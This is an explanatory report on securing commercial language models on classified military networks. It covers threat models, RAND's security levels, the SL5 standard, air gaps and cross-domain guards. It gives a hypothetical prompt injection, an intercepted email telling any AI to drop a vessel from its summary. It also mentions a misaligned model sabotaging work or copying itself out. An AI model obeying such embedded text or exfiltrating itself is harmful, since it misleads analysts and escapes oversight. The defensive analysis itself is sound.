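# Securing AI systems on classified networks, and whether security can be kept separate from rules on model behaviour

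## Classified networks, language models and the question of separation

Governments keep secret information on classified networks, which are separate from the public internet, and some now run commercial language models on them. A language model is a program that takes in text and generates more, a fragment at a time, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and their competitors built the best-known models for the public and ordinary businesses. Once the same models have been installed and secured on a classified network, an intelligence analyst can use them on secret material, for instance to summarise a week of field reports.

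Installing a language model on a classified network involves two kinds of decision. Engineers and security officers decide how to keep intruders out of the system and secrets inside it. Someone, possibly the same people, also decides what the model may do for its authorised users, such as whether it will help choose targets or sift citizens' communications. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, fell out with Anthropic over what the company's models may do, and then excluded the company as a security risk. The dispute added a legal side to what had been mostly an engineering question, whether a government can secure a model without also settling what the model may refuse.

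### Classification, clearance and networks

American officials classify information under a 2009 executive order. The order sets three levels, based on how much harm to national security an official could reasonably expect from unauthorised disclosure: damage for confidential, serious damage for secret, and exceptionally grave damage for top secret. Other countries use similar levels.

A clearance is an agency's judgement that it can trust a person with information up to a given level. To read any particular information, the person must also have signed a non-disclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, meaning that their work requires it. An analyst with a top secret clearance who follows shipping in the Baltic has no need-to-know for files on a missile programme in Asia, even though both sets of files carry the same marking. Compartments formalise need-to-know for the most sensitive material.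 Within a level, each compartment is open only to people whom an official has admitted by name. Sensitive compartmented information covers intelligence sources and methods, and Special Access Programs cover matters such as unannounced weapons.

Classified information travels on separate networks depending on its level. SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, carries information up to secret. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries top secret and compartmented information. Each works much like a private internet, with email, web pages and search. Someone who needs both, as well as the unclassified network, often has several computers on one desk.

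Cloud systems, where the department rents computing from a supplier's data centre, have an additional scale called Impact Level (IL). The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's communications, grades systems on this scale. The levels used for anything sensitive start at 4, and level 3 no longer exists.

| Grade | Most sensitive information covered | Corresponding network |
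|---|---|---|
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel or health records | Unclassified |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled unclassified information, and unclassified national security systems | Unclassified |
| IL6 | Information classified up to secret | SIPRNet |
| "IL7" | Top secret, in informal use | JWICS |

The last row puts "IL7" in quotation marks because the agency's published scale stops at 6. Officials and journalists still use the term, though not quite uniformly, and top secret is the safer reading. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes it as the grade for top secret and other highly sensitive information, while Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* mentions only "highly restricted data".

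An Impact Level describes a hosting environment and the service running in it. A model at IL5 runs in an environment that meets the department's rules for sensitive unclassified data. The level does not indicate whether the model's answers are accurate or which requests it will refuse.

### What a deployed model consists of

What people call "the model" on a classified network is an installation with at least six parts, and classified data enters each by a different route. Suppose an analyst on the secret network asks which ships have changed their pattern of calls at a certain port since March.

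The model itself consists of its weights, which are billions of numbers stored in files. The developer adjusted these numbers during training until the model predicted text well. They stay fixed while the model is in use, so the analyst's question does not change them. If the system seems to remember an earlier conversation, other software has stored the conversation and supplied it again. Classified data enters the weights only through training. If the department trains the model further on secret reports, the model may later reproduce passages from them, so it is prudent to handle the new weights as secret too. A commercial model trained on the public web may contain text that is still formally classified even before the department trains it, because a leak does not automatically declassify anything under the 2009 order.

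The serving software loads the weights onto processors, splits incoming text into short units called tokens, runs the calculation and returns the answer. It doesn't need classified data to work, but every question and answer passes through its memory. It commonly keeps intermediate results for a while to avoid repeating calculations, and if it crashes, the file that engineers use to diagnose the crash may contain the analyst's text.

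The prompt is everything the model receives for a single answer. It includes standing instructions from the system's operator, any earlier turns of the conversation, and the new question. The question alone may be classified, since it reveals that the United States is watching that port.

The model's weights contain no information about last week's shipping reports, so a search program looks through a store of documents, picks out the passages that seem relevant, and pastes them into the prompt. Most of the classified material usually enters through these retrieved documents. The search program works from an index that it built earlier by converting every document into numbers, and this index is a second copy of much of the documents' content in another form. If the index covers everything at the secret level, the search can show the analyst passages for which the analyst has no need-to-know.

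Tools are other programs that the model can run, such as a database query, a mapping service or an email client. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt. A model connected to tools in this way is an agent. Classified data enters the prompt in the results and leaves in the requests, which go to whatever system provides the tool. A query that names a ship and a date may reveal a good deal to anyone who can read that system's records.

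The logs record who asked what, which documents the search returned and how the model answered. Security staff need them to investigate misuse. But the logs also collect extracts from the work of everyone on the system, and a few months of entries can together show what a whole office is interested in, even if no single entry would.

A language model processes the operator's instructions, the analyst's question, the retrieved reports and the tool results as a single sequence of tokens. Developers put markers between the pieces and train the model to give them different weight, but no mechanism enforces the difference in the way that an operating system stops an ordinary user from altering its core files.

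### Who runs what at the end of 2026

The department opened GenAI.mil, a web portal for unclassified work, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. All three models run at IL5, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The department intends ChatGPT Mil for paperwork-heavy jobs in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

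The portal has grown quickly, but officials have given different user counts. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*, Harper (2026) reported that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, counted 1.7 million users among some 3 million personnel, with about half a million using it nearly every day. Mazol said roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the portal replaced its predecessors. A day later, Graham (2026) published *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The portal's weekly users cannot outnumber its total users, so the two officials presumably used counts from different dates or of different kinds.

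By May the department was counting hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil. Yet in September one official with access complained of being unable to build agents there, or to connect the portal to an inbox or other software (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Many of the "agents" in the official count may therefore be little more than saved instructions for a repeated task. Those would be much less dangerous, and less useful, than a model that can send messages and run code.

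Anthropic was the first AI company with models on the War Department's classified systems, where its Claude models ran inside products from Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. One of these products is the Maven Smart System, which the military uses in targeting. After the break with Anthropic, the department looked for replacements. In a May 2026 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, it announced deals with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All eight are to provide resources for IL6 and IL7 "for lawful operational use".

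Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, described the eight companies as a mix of those with proprietary models, those with open models and those that provide infrastructure, with Microsoft and Amazon in the last group. The announcement did not mean that all eight companies' software was already running. DefenseScoop could not establish which companies already had authorisation for classified networks, and Federal News Network found no date for the models' arrival. In late September Mazol still spoke of spreading the most capable models across SIPRNet, JWICS and the Special Access Programs as something yet to happen.

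Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to others, that everything on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved months before, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 11 October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" without any effect on operations. Stan reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026) that Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google among the successors, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, whose weights anyone may download.

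The two statements are consistent, but Sankar's adds less than it seems to. Michael said the Palantir systems had moved long before, and that the last tenth, still outstanding in September, was elsewhere. Sankar is best placed to know about the Palantir systems, whose move nobody doubted. Both men also had reasons to describe the change as easy. Michael had said months earlier, as Federal News Network reported, that the department could drop Anthropic's products quickly and without major disruption, and Sankar sells a product whose attraction is that customers can switch models. Still, little or nothing of Anthropic's probably remained in the department's classified work by December 2026.

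Michael argued that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of who was right in the episode, because the industry's leader changes every month or so. The department now intends to run several models side by side and replace them as they age. Anyone securing such a system has to assume that its models will change.

### Hardening, behaviour policy and three senses of "separate"

Security hardening reduces the ways someone can enter, alter, spy on or stop a system, whatever task its users give it. For example, if a model's weights are encrypted on disk, a thief who takes the disk without the key cannot read the weights, whether the model was used for travel forms or strike planning.

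Behaviour policy is the set of rules on which tasks a model may perform and which it must refuse. Developers can train these rules into the weights. Operators can enforce them with a runtime safeguard, which is software outside the model that scores, logs or blocks prompts and answers. The rules may also exist only as contract terms, called a usage policy. Anthropic's insistence that the department not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans is an example of behaviour policy. Such a rule applies even to a legitimate user with full clearance, working at an authorised terminal on a network that has never been breached.

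Security and rules on model behaviour overlap in defences against prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose one of the shipping reports in the analyst's prompt came from an intercepted email, and the sender, guessing who might read it, had added a line telling any AI system to leave a certain vessel out of its summary. Because reports and orders reach the model in the same run of tokens, developers train models to ignore instructions that appear inside documents. This training is security hardening because it protects against attackers, and it is also a behaviour policy because it determines whose instructions the model follows. A model trained too strongly to ignore such instructions might disregard a genuine tasking order because it arrived as an attachment.

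Whether hardening and behaviour policy are separate therefore depends on what "separate" means, and people who argue about it often mean different things.

Security and rules on model behaviour are separate in the organisational sense if different people may be responsible for them. A security official could be responsible for the network, the encryption and the access lists, while a policy office, a commander, a legislature or the supplier decided what the model may refuse. This division of responsibility leaves open whether one party's decisions would undermine the other's work.

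In the technical sense, security and rules on model behaviour are separate if engineers can change one without weakening the other. Suppose the department has a model retrained so that it no longer refuses questions about the effects of explosives. The new version might be less reliable than the old one at ignoring orders hidden in documents. Whether it is may well depend on where the rule is implemented. Engineers can remove a filter outside the model without changing the weights, but a refusal learned in training shares those weights with everything else the model has learned.

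Security and rules on model behaviour are legally separate if a limit on behaviour does not itself count as a security risk. American law allows the government to designate a supplier a supply-chain risk, which is a formal finding that its product could be manipulated to harm government systems. The Pentagon applied this designation to Anthropic after the dispute over terms. A district judge ruled against the Pentagon in August 2026. An appeals court upheld the exclusion in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In late November, Morse thought it likely that the full court would rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

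Security and rules on model behaviour can be separate in one sense but not in others. For example, a department could give a policy office responsibility for what a model refuses to do, then find that the office's first change to the weights made the model easier to hijack. A supplier could also put its restrictions only in a contract, not in software, and still lose its place on the network because of them.

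## Deciding what to protect, from whom, and where the model runs

Securing a classified system starts with a threat model, which states what is worth attacking, who might attack it and how, and which attacks the owner will try to stop. For an ordinary government database, one organisation owns everything worth attacking. When a commercial language model runs on a secret network, the government usually owns the secrets and the vendor owns the weights, and each has some reason to worry about the other.

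### Four assets

Classified data is the most obvious asset, and it is spread through most of the installation, from the analyst's question to the logs. A breach can happen without any data leaving the building, for example if a colleague with no need-to-know reads the analyst's results.

The weights are the vendor's main asset. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and a thief could run it without restrictions or monitoring. Copying matters much less if a model's weights are already public, unless the department trains the model further on secret reports. In that case, the government would bear the loss.

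Integrity of outputs means that the answer reflects the evidence and nobody has tampered with the way the system produced it. An attacker could alter the weights, the index or a single report so that one vessel drops out of the summary. No secret would leak, and the access records would look normal. The analyst would struggle to notice the omission, because they asked the question without knowing the answer.

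Availability means the system works when people need it. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes attackers who send inputs that take unusually heavy computation, until the service slows or stops. An attacker can get the same result by disabling the building's power or cooling.

The owner has to rank these assets, because protecting one can compromise another. RAND's strictest level puts security well ahead of availability. It would, for example, bar engineers from connecting an outside device to an isolated network even to diagnose a critical fault. That rule is reasonable for a company guarding its weights, but a headquarters that loses its model during an air attack might prefer to risk connecting the device.

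### Four kinds of adversary

Of all attackers, foreign intelligence services have the most money and patience. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes their strongest operations as comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known and a budget of up to $1 billion. Such a service could want any of the four assets.

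Much of the effort to keep strangers out does nothing to stop insiders, who already have a clearance and a login. They include administrators who can read every log as well as disgruntled analysts. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on much else but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

A compromised supplier can deliver an attack inside something the government meant to install, such as a software library, a chip or a new version of the model. RAND's advice on monitoring the supply chain covers air conditioners too. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, says AI data centres currently depend on some components made in China.

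Someone with no clearance and no connection to the network can still attack the model by writing a hostile document that the government collects and feeds to it. Intelligence agencies collect their adversaries' writing on purpose. Guo and Tomlinson argue that developers cannot deal with this kind of attack through the model alone, and that the surrounding infrastructure has to reduce the risk.

Four assets and four adversaries make sixteen combinations, and threat modelling consists mostly of going through them. Whoever wrote an intercepted email is unlikely to steal the weights but has a fair chance of distorting a summary. An over-curious analyst threatens classified data but hardly threatens the power supply. For each combination, the owner asks what route the attacker would take, what damage would result, and whether an existing defence blocks that route. The owner will accept the risk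 in some combinations.

### Government and vendor as threats to each other

The government does not want the vendor to see its prompts, because the prompts alone can be secret and many of the vendor's engineers have no clearance. The vendor wants to prevent copying of its weights, because a customer who had them could pass them to a competitor, lose them to a spy, or retrain the model to remove its refusals.

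The vendor also worries about friendly governments. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is foreign, but it warns that companies will find security much harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets within their own borders.

Where the model runs affects whether the vendor's weights or the government's prompts are more exposed. If it runs on the vendor's machines, the vendor keeps the weights and could in principle read the prompts. If it runs on the government's machines, the government holds the weights and can keep its prompts from the vendor. NTIA, a telecommunications agency within the US Commerce Department, observed that running a model locally helps protect data but limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse, compared with access through the developer's own interface.

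Confidential computing might ease this conflict. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's administrators cannot read it. A vendor's model could then run on a computer without revealing its weights to the owner. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it as a next step. But Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. A government that owns the hardware can open the case and put probes on the chip, so the vendor still relies partly on trust and on its contract.

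### RAND's five levels

RAND wanted companies and officials to have a common way of stating how much security a model's weights needed. It interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It then assigned defences to five security levels, generally placing each defence at the level of the weakest attacker who could carry out the theft it guards against. Each level also includes the defences of the levels below it.

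| Level | Attacker the level is meant to stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual hackers, capable groups on low-priority targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber powers in their standard operations | Operations a top state can mount over 100 times a year |
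| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations those states care about most |

RAND's requirements rise steeply at the higher levels, from two independent layers of security at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND was also less confident about the protection SL5 would provide. It said that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that one "could plausibly" make this claim for an SL5 system. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security agencies.

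The lower levels are better supported than the upper ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined great power. The matching of attackers to levels is also dated. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND work, expects AI models to make less well-resourced attackers increasingly capable, so stronger defences may now be needed against a criminal group that SL3 would have stopped in 2024.

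RAND grades a system's security by the attacker it can withstand, not by how sensitive its data is. Its SL5 level calls for protection equivalent to that of top secret compartmented information. SL5 is easy to confuse with the Defense Department's IL5, which covers only unclassified material.

### The Security Level 5 standard

RAND offered its benchmarks as advice and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, set out to write requirements for the top level, SL5. Its host organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that the best current practice at leading AI companies does not reach that level. The task force wants those companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within about six months of deciding to. Security staff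 from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, as did a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. Version 0.1 of the requirements appeared in March 2026.

The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. A control is a single requirement, often with blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one control requires vestibules with interlocking doors at locations the organisation chooses, to stop people from following someone else in. The overlay keeps NIST's wording and specifies the locations as every entrance to and exit from the rooms that hold protected systems. An organisation that already follows the catalogue can therefore see what SL5 adds.

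Version 0.1 contains 43 controls from ten of the catalogue's families:

| Control family | Controls |
|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 |
| System and services acquisition | 5 |
| System and information integrity | 5 |
| Access control | 4 |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 |
| Personnel security | 3 |
| Configuration management | 1 |
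| Identification and authentication | 1 |
| Program management | 1 |

About a third of these controls deal with buying equipment or checking suppliers. The task force started with whatever takes years to arrange. For example, a chip's security features have to be in the design before manufacturing starts.

The standard groups its measures into five streams. The network stream disconnects the whole system from outside networks (an air gap) and keeps the weights in smaller enclaves inside it. The physical stream is based partly on the American rules for rooms that hold compartmented intelligence, including shielding against stray radio signals. The machine stream requires AI processors to protect the model even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. The personnel stream sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, as a private substitute for government clearances. The supply chain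 stream covers components and incoming data. A company has to hold that data in a separate area and screen it before any model can read it.

The rules on incoming data bring part of behaviour policy into a security standard. Thiergart and colleagues treat jailbreak attempts (inputs written to make a model break its own rules) as malicious code, alongside poisoned training data. This makes sense for input from a stranger, but on a military network the author of a "jailbreak" might be an authorised officer whose legitimate question the model keeps refusing. Someone has to decide what the model should refuse before a screening program can distinguish an attack from a legitimate request.

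Version 0.1 leaves much to later versions. The full overlay is to build on the Defense Department's IL6 requirements, but the mapping to them is not yet included. Version 0.1 acknowledges that a misaligned model might sabotage work or try to copy itself out, but has no measures specific to that threat. It also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, whether anyone can reliably detect hostile content, and whether long-distance links between sites can be secured against a state.

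A defence ministry has an advantage on some of these measures because it already has security clearances and can use government-grade encryption devices that private companies ordinarily cannot buy. But the task force wrote the standard to protect AI companies' own assets, mainly for a company close to automating its research. A ministry that runs a finished model for its analysts can use many of the measures but will still need its own threat model.

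Other standards are in development. A July 2026 NIST workshop scheduled talks on the SL5 overlay, a separate RAND standard for SL3, a government framework for AI data centres, and an adaptation of the rules for secure rooms (NIST, 2026). None of these automatically binds a classified network. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, for example, carries NIST's usual notice that its guidelines do not apply to national security systems without approval from the officials responsible for them.

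### Where the model runs

Where the model runs settles much of the dispute between government and vendor, because whoever controls the machines has most of the practical power over what is on them. The table compares three hosting arrangements and shows what tends to follow from physical control alone, though a contract can change many of the entries. "The link" is the connection between the users and the main data centre.

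| | Vendor-operated classified cloud | Government-owned hardware | Devices in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The cloud operator, on machines reserved for classified work | The government, possibly in encrypted form | Whoever has the device, including an enemy who captures it |
| Who can update the model | The vendor, with government approval | Government staff, using files from the vendor | The unit or its depot, when the device is within reach |
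| Who sees the logs | The government, and potentially the operator's cleared staff | The government; the vendor sees only what it receives | Nobody until someone collects them |
| What fails if the link is cut | Everything, for users on the far side | The service for remote users; people on site can carry on | New documents, remote tools, updates and central monitoring; the model itself still runs |

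In a classified cloud, "the vendor" may mean both the model's developer and a separate cloud operator. A developer whose model runs on Microsoft's or Amazon's infrastructure may have to trust that operator as well as the government. Cloud deployment suits developers who want to keep control of their weights, and it is the only kind OpenAI's terms with the department allow.

Government-owned hardware gives the department the most independence. The department can keep an old version for as long as it likes, and a vendor that withdraws support cannot switch off a copy already running, unless the copy needs the vendor's permission to start. But the department also has to do maintenance that the vendor would otherwise do. If a researcher finds a flaw in the serving software, government staff have to obtain the fix, test it and carry it onto the network.

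A field device might be a laptop in a command vehicle or a computer on a ship. The main reason to accept its drawbacks is that it can keep answering questions when an enemy jams the radio. Its model usually has to be smaller, because the device has less memory and power than a data centre. Its documents start to go out of date once it disconnects, and headquarters cannot cancel a captured user's access until it reconnects. The vendor of a valuable closed model has to assume that an enemy could obtain and examine any device it supplies.

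Where the model runs also affects who can enforce rules on its behaviour. Whoever updates the model can change what it refuses, and whoever reads the logs can check whether users follow the usage policy. Suppose a vendor forbids mass surveillance in its contract and then delivers the weights to a government data centre. Unless the contract also gives the vendor some right of inspection, it has to take the government's word that nobody is breaking the rule.

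### Defences built for a different attack

A system can meet a demanding standard and still fail against an attacker the standard does not cover. RAND's 2024 security levels cover only the theft of model weights. RAND deliberately excluded model integrity and availability, misuse through legitimate interfaces, and prompt injection that does not lead to code execution. An official who reads "SL4" as a general safety grade would be relying on it for protection it was not designed to give.

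Suppose the department installs a model and protects its weights very well. It encrypts the weight files, requires two people to approve any access to them, and uses hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines. To get the search program working quickly, an engineer lets it read every document on the secret network. An analyst who works on shipping then asks about a missile programme, and the system returns a good summary of files the analyst has no right to see, even though every protection on the weights worked as intended.

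The limit on outgoing data would not protect secrets, because they are so much smaller than the weights. A limit strict enough that copying one terabyte of weights would take about three years still allows roughly ten kilobytes a second. A page of plain text is about three kilobytes, so nearly 300,000 pages could leave each day.

Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard would not catch the engineer's mistake either. One of its four access control entries requires two people to approve sensitive operations, and the other three cover screening incoming data. The ordinary rules on who may read what are in the baseline it builds on, and they would prevent the breach only if someone applied them to the search program as well as to the analyst.

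The opposite mistake is also possible. A department worried about the vendor reading its prompts might move the model onto its own hardware and cut off the vendor's access to the logs. If only the vendor had been checking for misuse, and the department appoints nobody to take over, the prompts are safer from the vendor but an insider misusing the model is less likely to be caught.

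## Isolating the system and moving models and data across the boundary

Once the owner has decided where the model will run, engineers isolate that location from less trusted networks, if possible with an air gap, and then move the model in. Commercial language models are poorly suited to running behind an air gap because developers build them on machines with constant internet access, and the surrounding software often fetches missing parts from public websites as it starts. Analysts also need new documents every day, and some of their answers have to go to people on other networks. So even a well-isolated system has data crossing its boundary, and most of the work of isolating it goes into controlling that traffic.

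An air gap separates a whole network from everything outside it, so an air-gapped network can still span a continent. SIPRNet links bases around the world, and the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues lets a company join several sites into one closed network over long-distance lines. Traffic on each line has to pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose it.

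### Bringing a model in

Suppose the department wants to give its shipping analysts a new model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Engineers start on a machine outside the classified network that can reach the developer. There they collect the weight files, the settings, the serving software, the processor drivers and every library that any of these depends on. On a connected system, a forgotten library can be downloaded in a minute, but here it has to go through the whole inspection process by itself. It therefore helps to rehearse the installation on a disconnected copy of the target system to see what is missing.

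The engineers then check that they have the files the developer meant to send by calculating each file's cryptographic hash and comparing it with the one on the developer's list. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the entire file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. But an attacker who replaced both the files and the list would pass this check, so the developer also signs the list with a secret key, and the government verifies the signature with a matching public key. The government should get the public key separately, for instance in person when the two sides sign the contract. A valid signature shows who sent the files, but doesn't protect against tampering before the developer signed.

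Next, the files cross the boundary over a one-way link or on a hand-carried drive. Security staff typically use a new drive, encrypt it, record its serial number, and never let it leave the classified side once it has been connected there.

The files first go to a staging area, which Thiergart and colleagues want physically separate from the internal systems, and automated scanners examine them there. Files that the scanners flag or can't process go into quarantine, where people review all of them or a sample large enough to show whether the scanners work. Scanning is useful for the software but reveals much less about the weights. A scanner can confirm that a weight file has the right structure and contains only numbers, but it can't determine what a trillion numbers will make the model do. For the weights, the department depends mainly on the hash, the signature and its judgment of the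 developer.

Engineers then recalculate the hashes to check that nothing changed in transit, and install the system from local copies. In the innermost enclaves of the SL5 design, only software that staff have tested and signed can run, and nobody may write and run code there interactively.

Before any classified data enters the system, the engineers should test whether it tries to reach outside addresses. They record its network traffic from startup through a few days of ordinary jobs and look for such attempts. Commercial software makes many of them for harmless reasons, such as checking a licence, reporting usage statistics or looking for updates. The attempts fail behind a real air gap, but they can still make the system hang, and they would succeed if somebody later connected the network by mistake. The engineers also need to try to connect across the boundary from every machine in the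 installation, including those that run the model's tools. A replacement model goes through the same steps and normally needs fresh approval.

### Diodes, guards and "Raise the Bar"

A cross-domain solution is a device that moves data between networks of different classification. *Birds of a Feather* (Bachicha, 2022), a talk by a security architect at Sandia National Laboratories, lists two common ways to build such a system: a one-way data diode, or "sneakernet", which means carrying the data across by hand.

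A data diode is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. In the usual design, a single optical fibre connects a light source on the sending side to a sensor on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source, so neither a software fault nor an intruder can make it send anything back. A diode that points into the secret network therefore lets documents in and keeps secrets from leaving by the same route, but it does not screen the contents of incoming documents.

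Ordinary network protocols don't work over a diode because they need the receiver to confirm each piece of data. The equipment has to end the connection on the sending side and begin a new one on the receiving side, according to *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, a page by Owl Cyber Defense, which sells these devices. The receiver cannot request lost data again, so the sender adds redundant data from which the receiver can rebuild what is missing.

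At one byte per parameter, the trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte. Over a one-way link of one gigabit per second the sum is:

- 1,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 = 8,000,000,000,000 bits
- 8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours
- With 20 per cent redundancy, 8,000 × 1.2 = 9,600 seconds, or about 2.7 hours

With an ideal erasure code and 20 per cent redundancy, the receiver can rebuild the whole file even if the link loses up to a sixth of the data sent. Storing the model at two bytes per parameter instead of one would double the transfer time.

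Either way, the transfer is a small part of the wait, because inspection and approval take far longer. Even if they took only a week, the transfer would account for less than 2 per cent of the total. A link ten times faster would cut the transfer to 16 minutes but hardly change when analysts get the model.

A guard is a computer at the boundary that examines content and then passes it, alters it or blocks it. It may check that a file is the type it appears to be, rebuild a document in a simpler format to strip out hidden code, and look for classification markings. Owl's page adds that engineers should build each filtering function independently, so that one flaw does not defeat them all, and should leave no route around the filters.

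Guards work best on rigid formats. If a ship's position report has a fixed field for latitude, the guard can reject any value above 90 degrees. Free text, which language models produce, is much harder to check. Suppose an analyst asks the model for an unclassified summary of ten secret reports, to send to a coastguard. A guard can check that the file contains no program and has the right marking, but it can't reliably judge whether a sentence gives away how somebody obtained the information, so a person has to decide. Because the model writes summaries in seconds and a person must still review each one, using it may simply lengthen the reviewer's queue.

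In the United States, an office of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the requirements for these devices. Its strategy, Raise the Bar, covers their design, development, assessment, installation and use, and the office keeps a list of products that comply, according to Bachicha. It also runs a testing programme so that every device faces the same tests, according to CSIAC (2024), a Defense Department information centre for cybersecurity. Green Hills Software, a supplier of high-security operating systems, says the requirements first appeared in 2018 and go well beyond the general government controls for managing cyber risk. Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to “raise the bar” on cybersecurity* reported that a presidential memorandum of January 2022 required agencies to inventory their cross-domain solutions and to report their progress towards the new requirements,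 including any lack of funding.

The stricter filtering has drawbacks. In *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*, Owl Cyber Defense predicted that it would affect price, performance and operating procedures, and that some suppliers would leave the market. Owl benefits if customers think the work is difficult, but the prediction is plausible because independent filters mean more parts to build and test. A compliant device may still pass a well-formed document that contains a hostile instruction in plain English. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection is not enough against sophisticated adversaries.

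### The room around the machine

Someone outside the building may be able to learn what a computer is doing without connecting to it. Working electronics give off faint radio signals and cause small variations in the power supply, and a listener with good equipment can sometimes recover data from them. The American term for both the problem and the defences against it is TEMPEST.

The physical rules come from Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, which governs rooms for sensitive compartmented information. According to the SL5 draft's summary, the walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that also muffles sound. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must be shielded and impossible to open. When the room is empty, guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if material is left in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is in approved safes.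 Builders guard against emanations with radio shielding and equipment that smooths the power supply.

The SL5 draft is stricter than the rules for ordinary secure rooms. For example, those rules require hardened, alarmed conduit only around cables that carry unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires it around any cable that carries traffic out of the secure area from a system holding the weights. The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the protected rooms.

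AI hardware makes such a room harder to build because it needs a great deal of power and cooling, and builders have to protect every opening where a cable or pipe enters. Few commercial data centres already have comparable protection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that, outside classified sites, current data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emanations. A ministry that wants to convert a commercial building may therefore need longer to build the room than to set up the model.

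### Los Alamos and NATO

The best-documented installation is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer the laboratory shares with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), as quoted by van der Weij on the forum LessWrong.

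On 28 August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, which has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processors and was then the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer. The laboratory planned to use it for work such as studying how plutonium ages. According to the announcement, Venado had moved to a classified network "earlier this year". Vox puts the move in August. If Vox is right, the weights reached Venado about three months before the laboratory isolated it, so an entire computer crossed the boundary with a model already on it. Engineers would have been able to fix most problems while they could still download what they needed. The public accounts do not make clear how the laboratory inspected the files, or who has held the keys to the weights since.

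Google Cloud (2025) announced in November 2025 that NATO's communications agency had chosen an air-gapped version of Google's cloud for NATO's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre. The centre, in Bydgoszcz, Poland, studies the lessons of Russia's war against Ukraine, and the system is to handle classified work. The air-gapped product includes Google's Gemini model and machine translation, but not necessarily all of Google's AI features, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The Stack reported that Britain's Ministry of Defence had signed a contract with Google for secret, air-gapped work ten weeks earlier.

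These announcements show that the contracts exist, but little about how the systems perform. Google Cloud lists both IL6 and top secret authorisations for the product, so it has been through American approval. For a European customer, the air gap also keeps a foreign supplier out of the system, though the customer still depends on that supplier for new models and security fixes.

### Threats that are already inside

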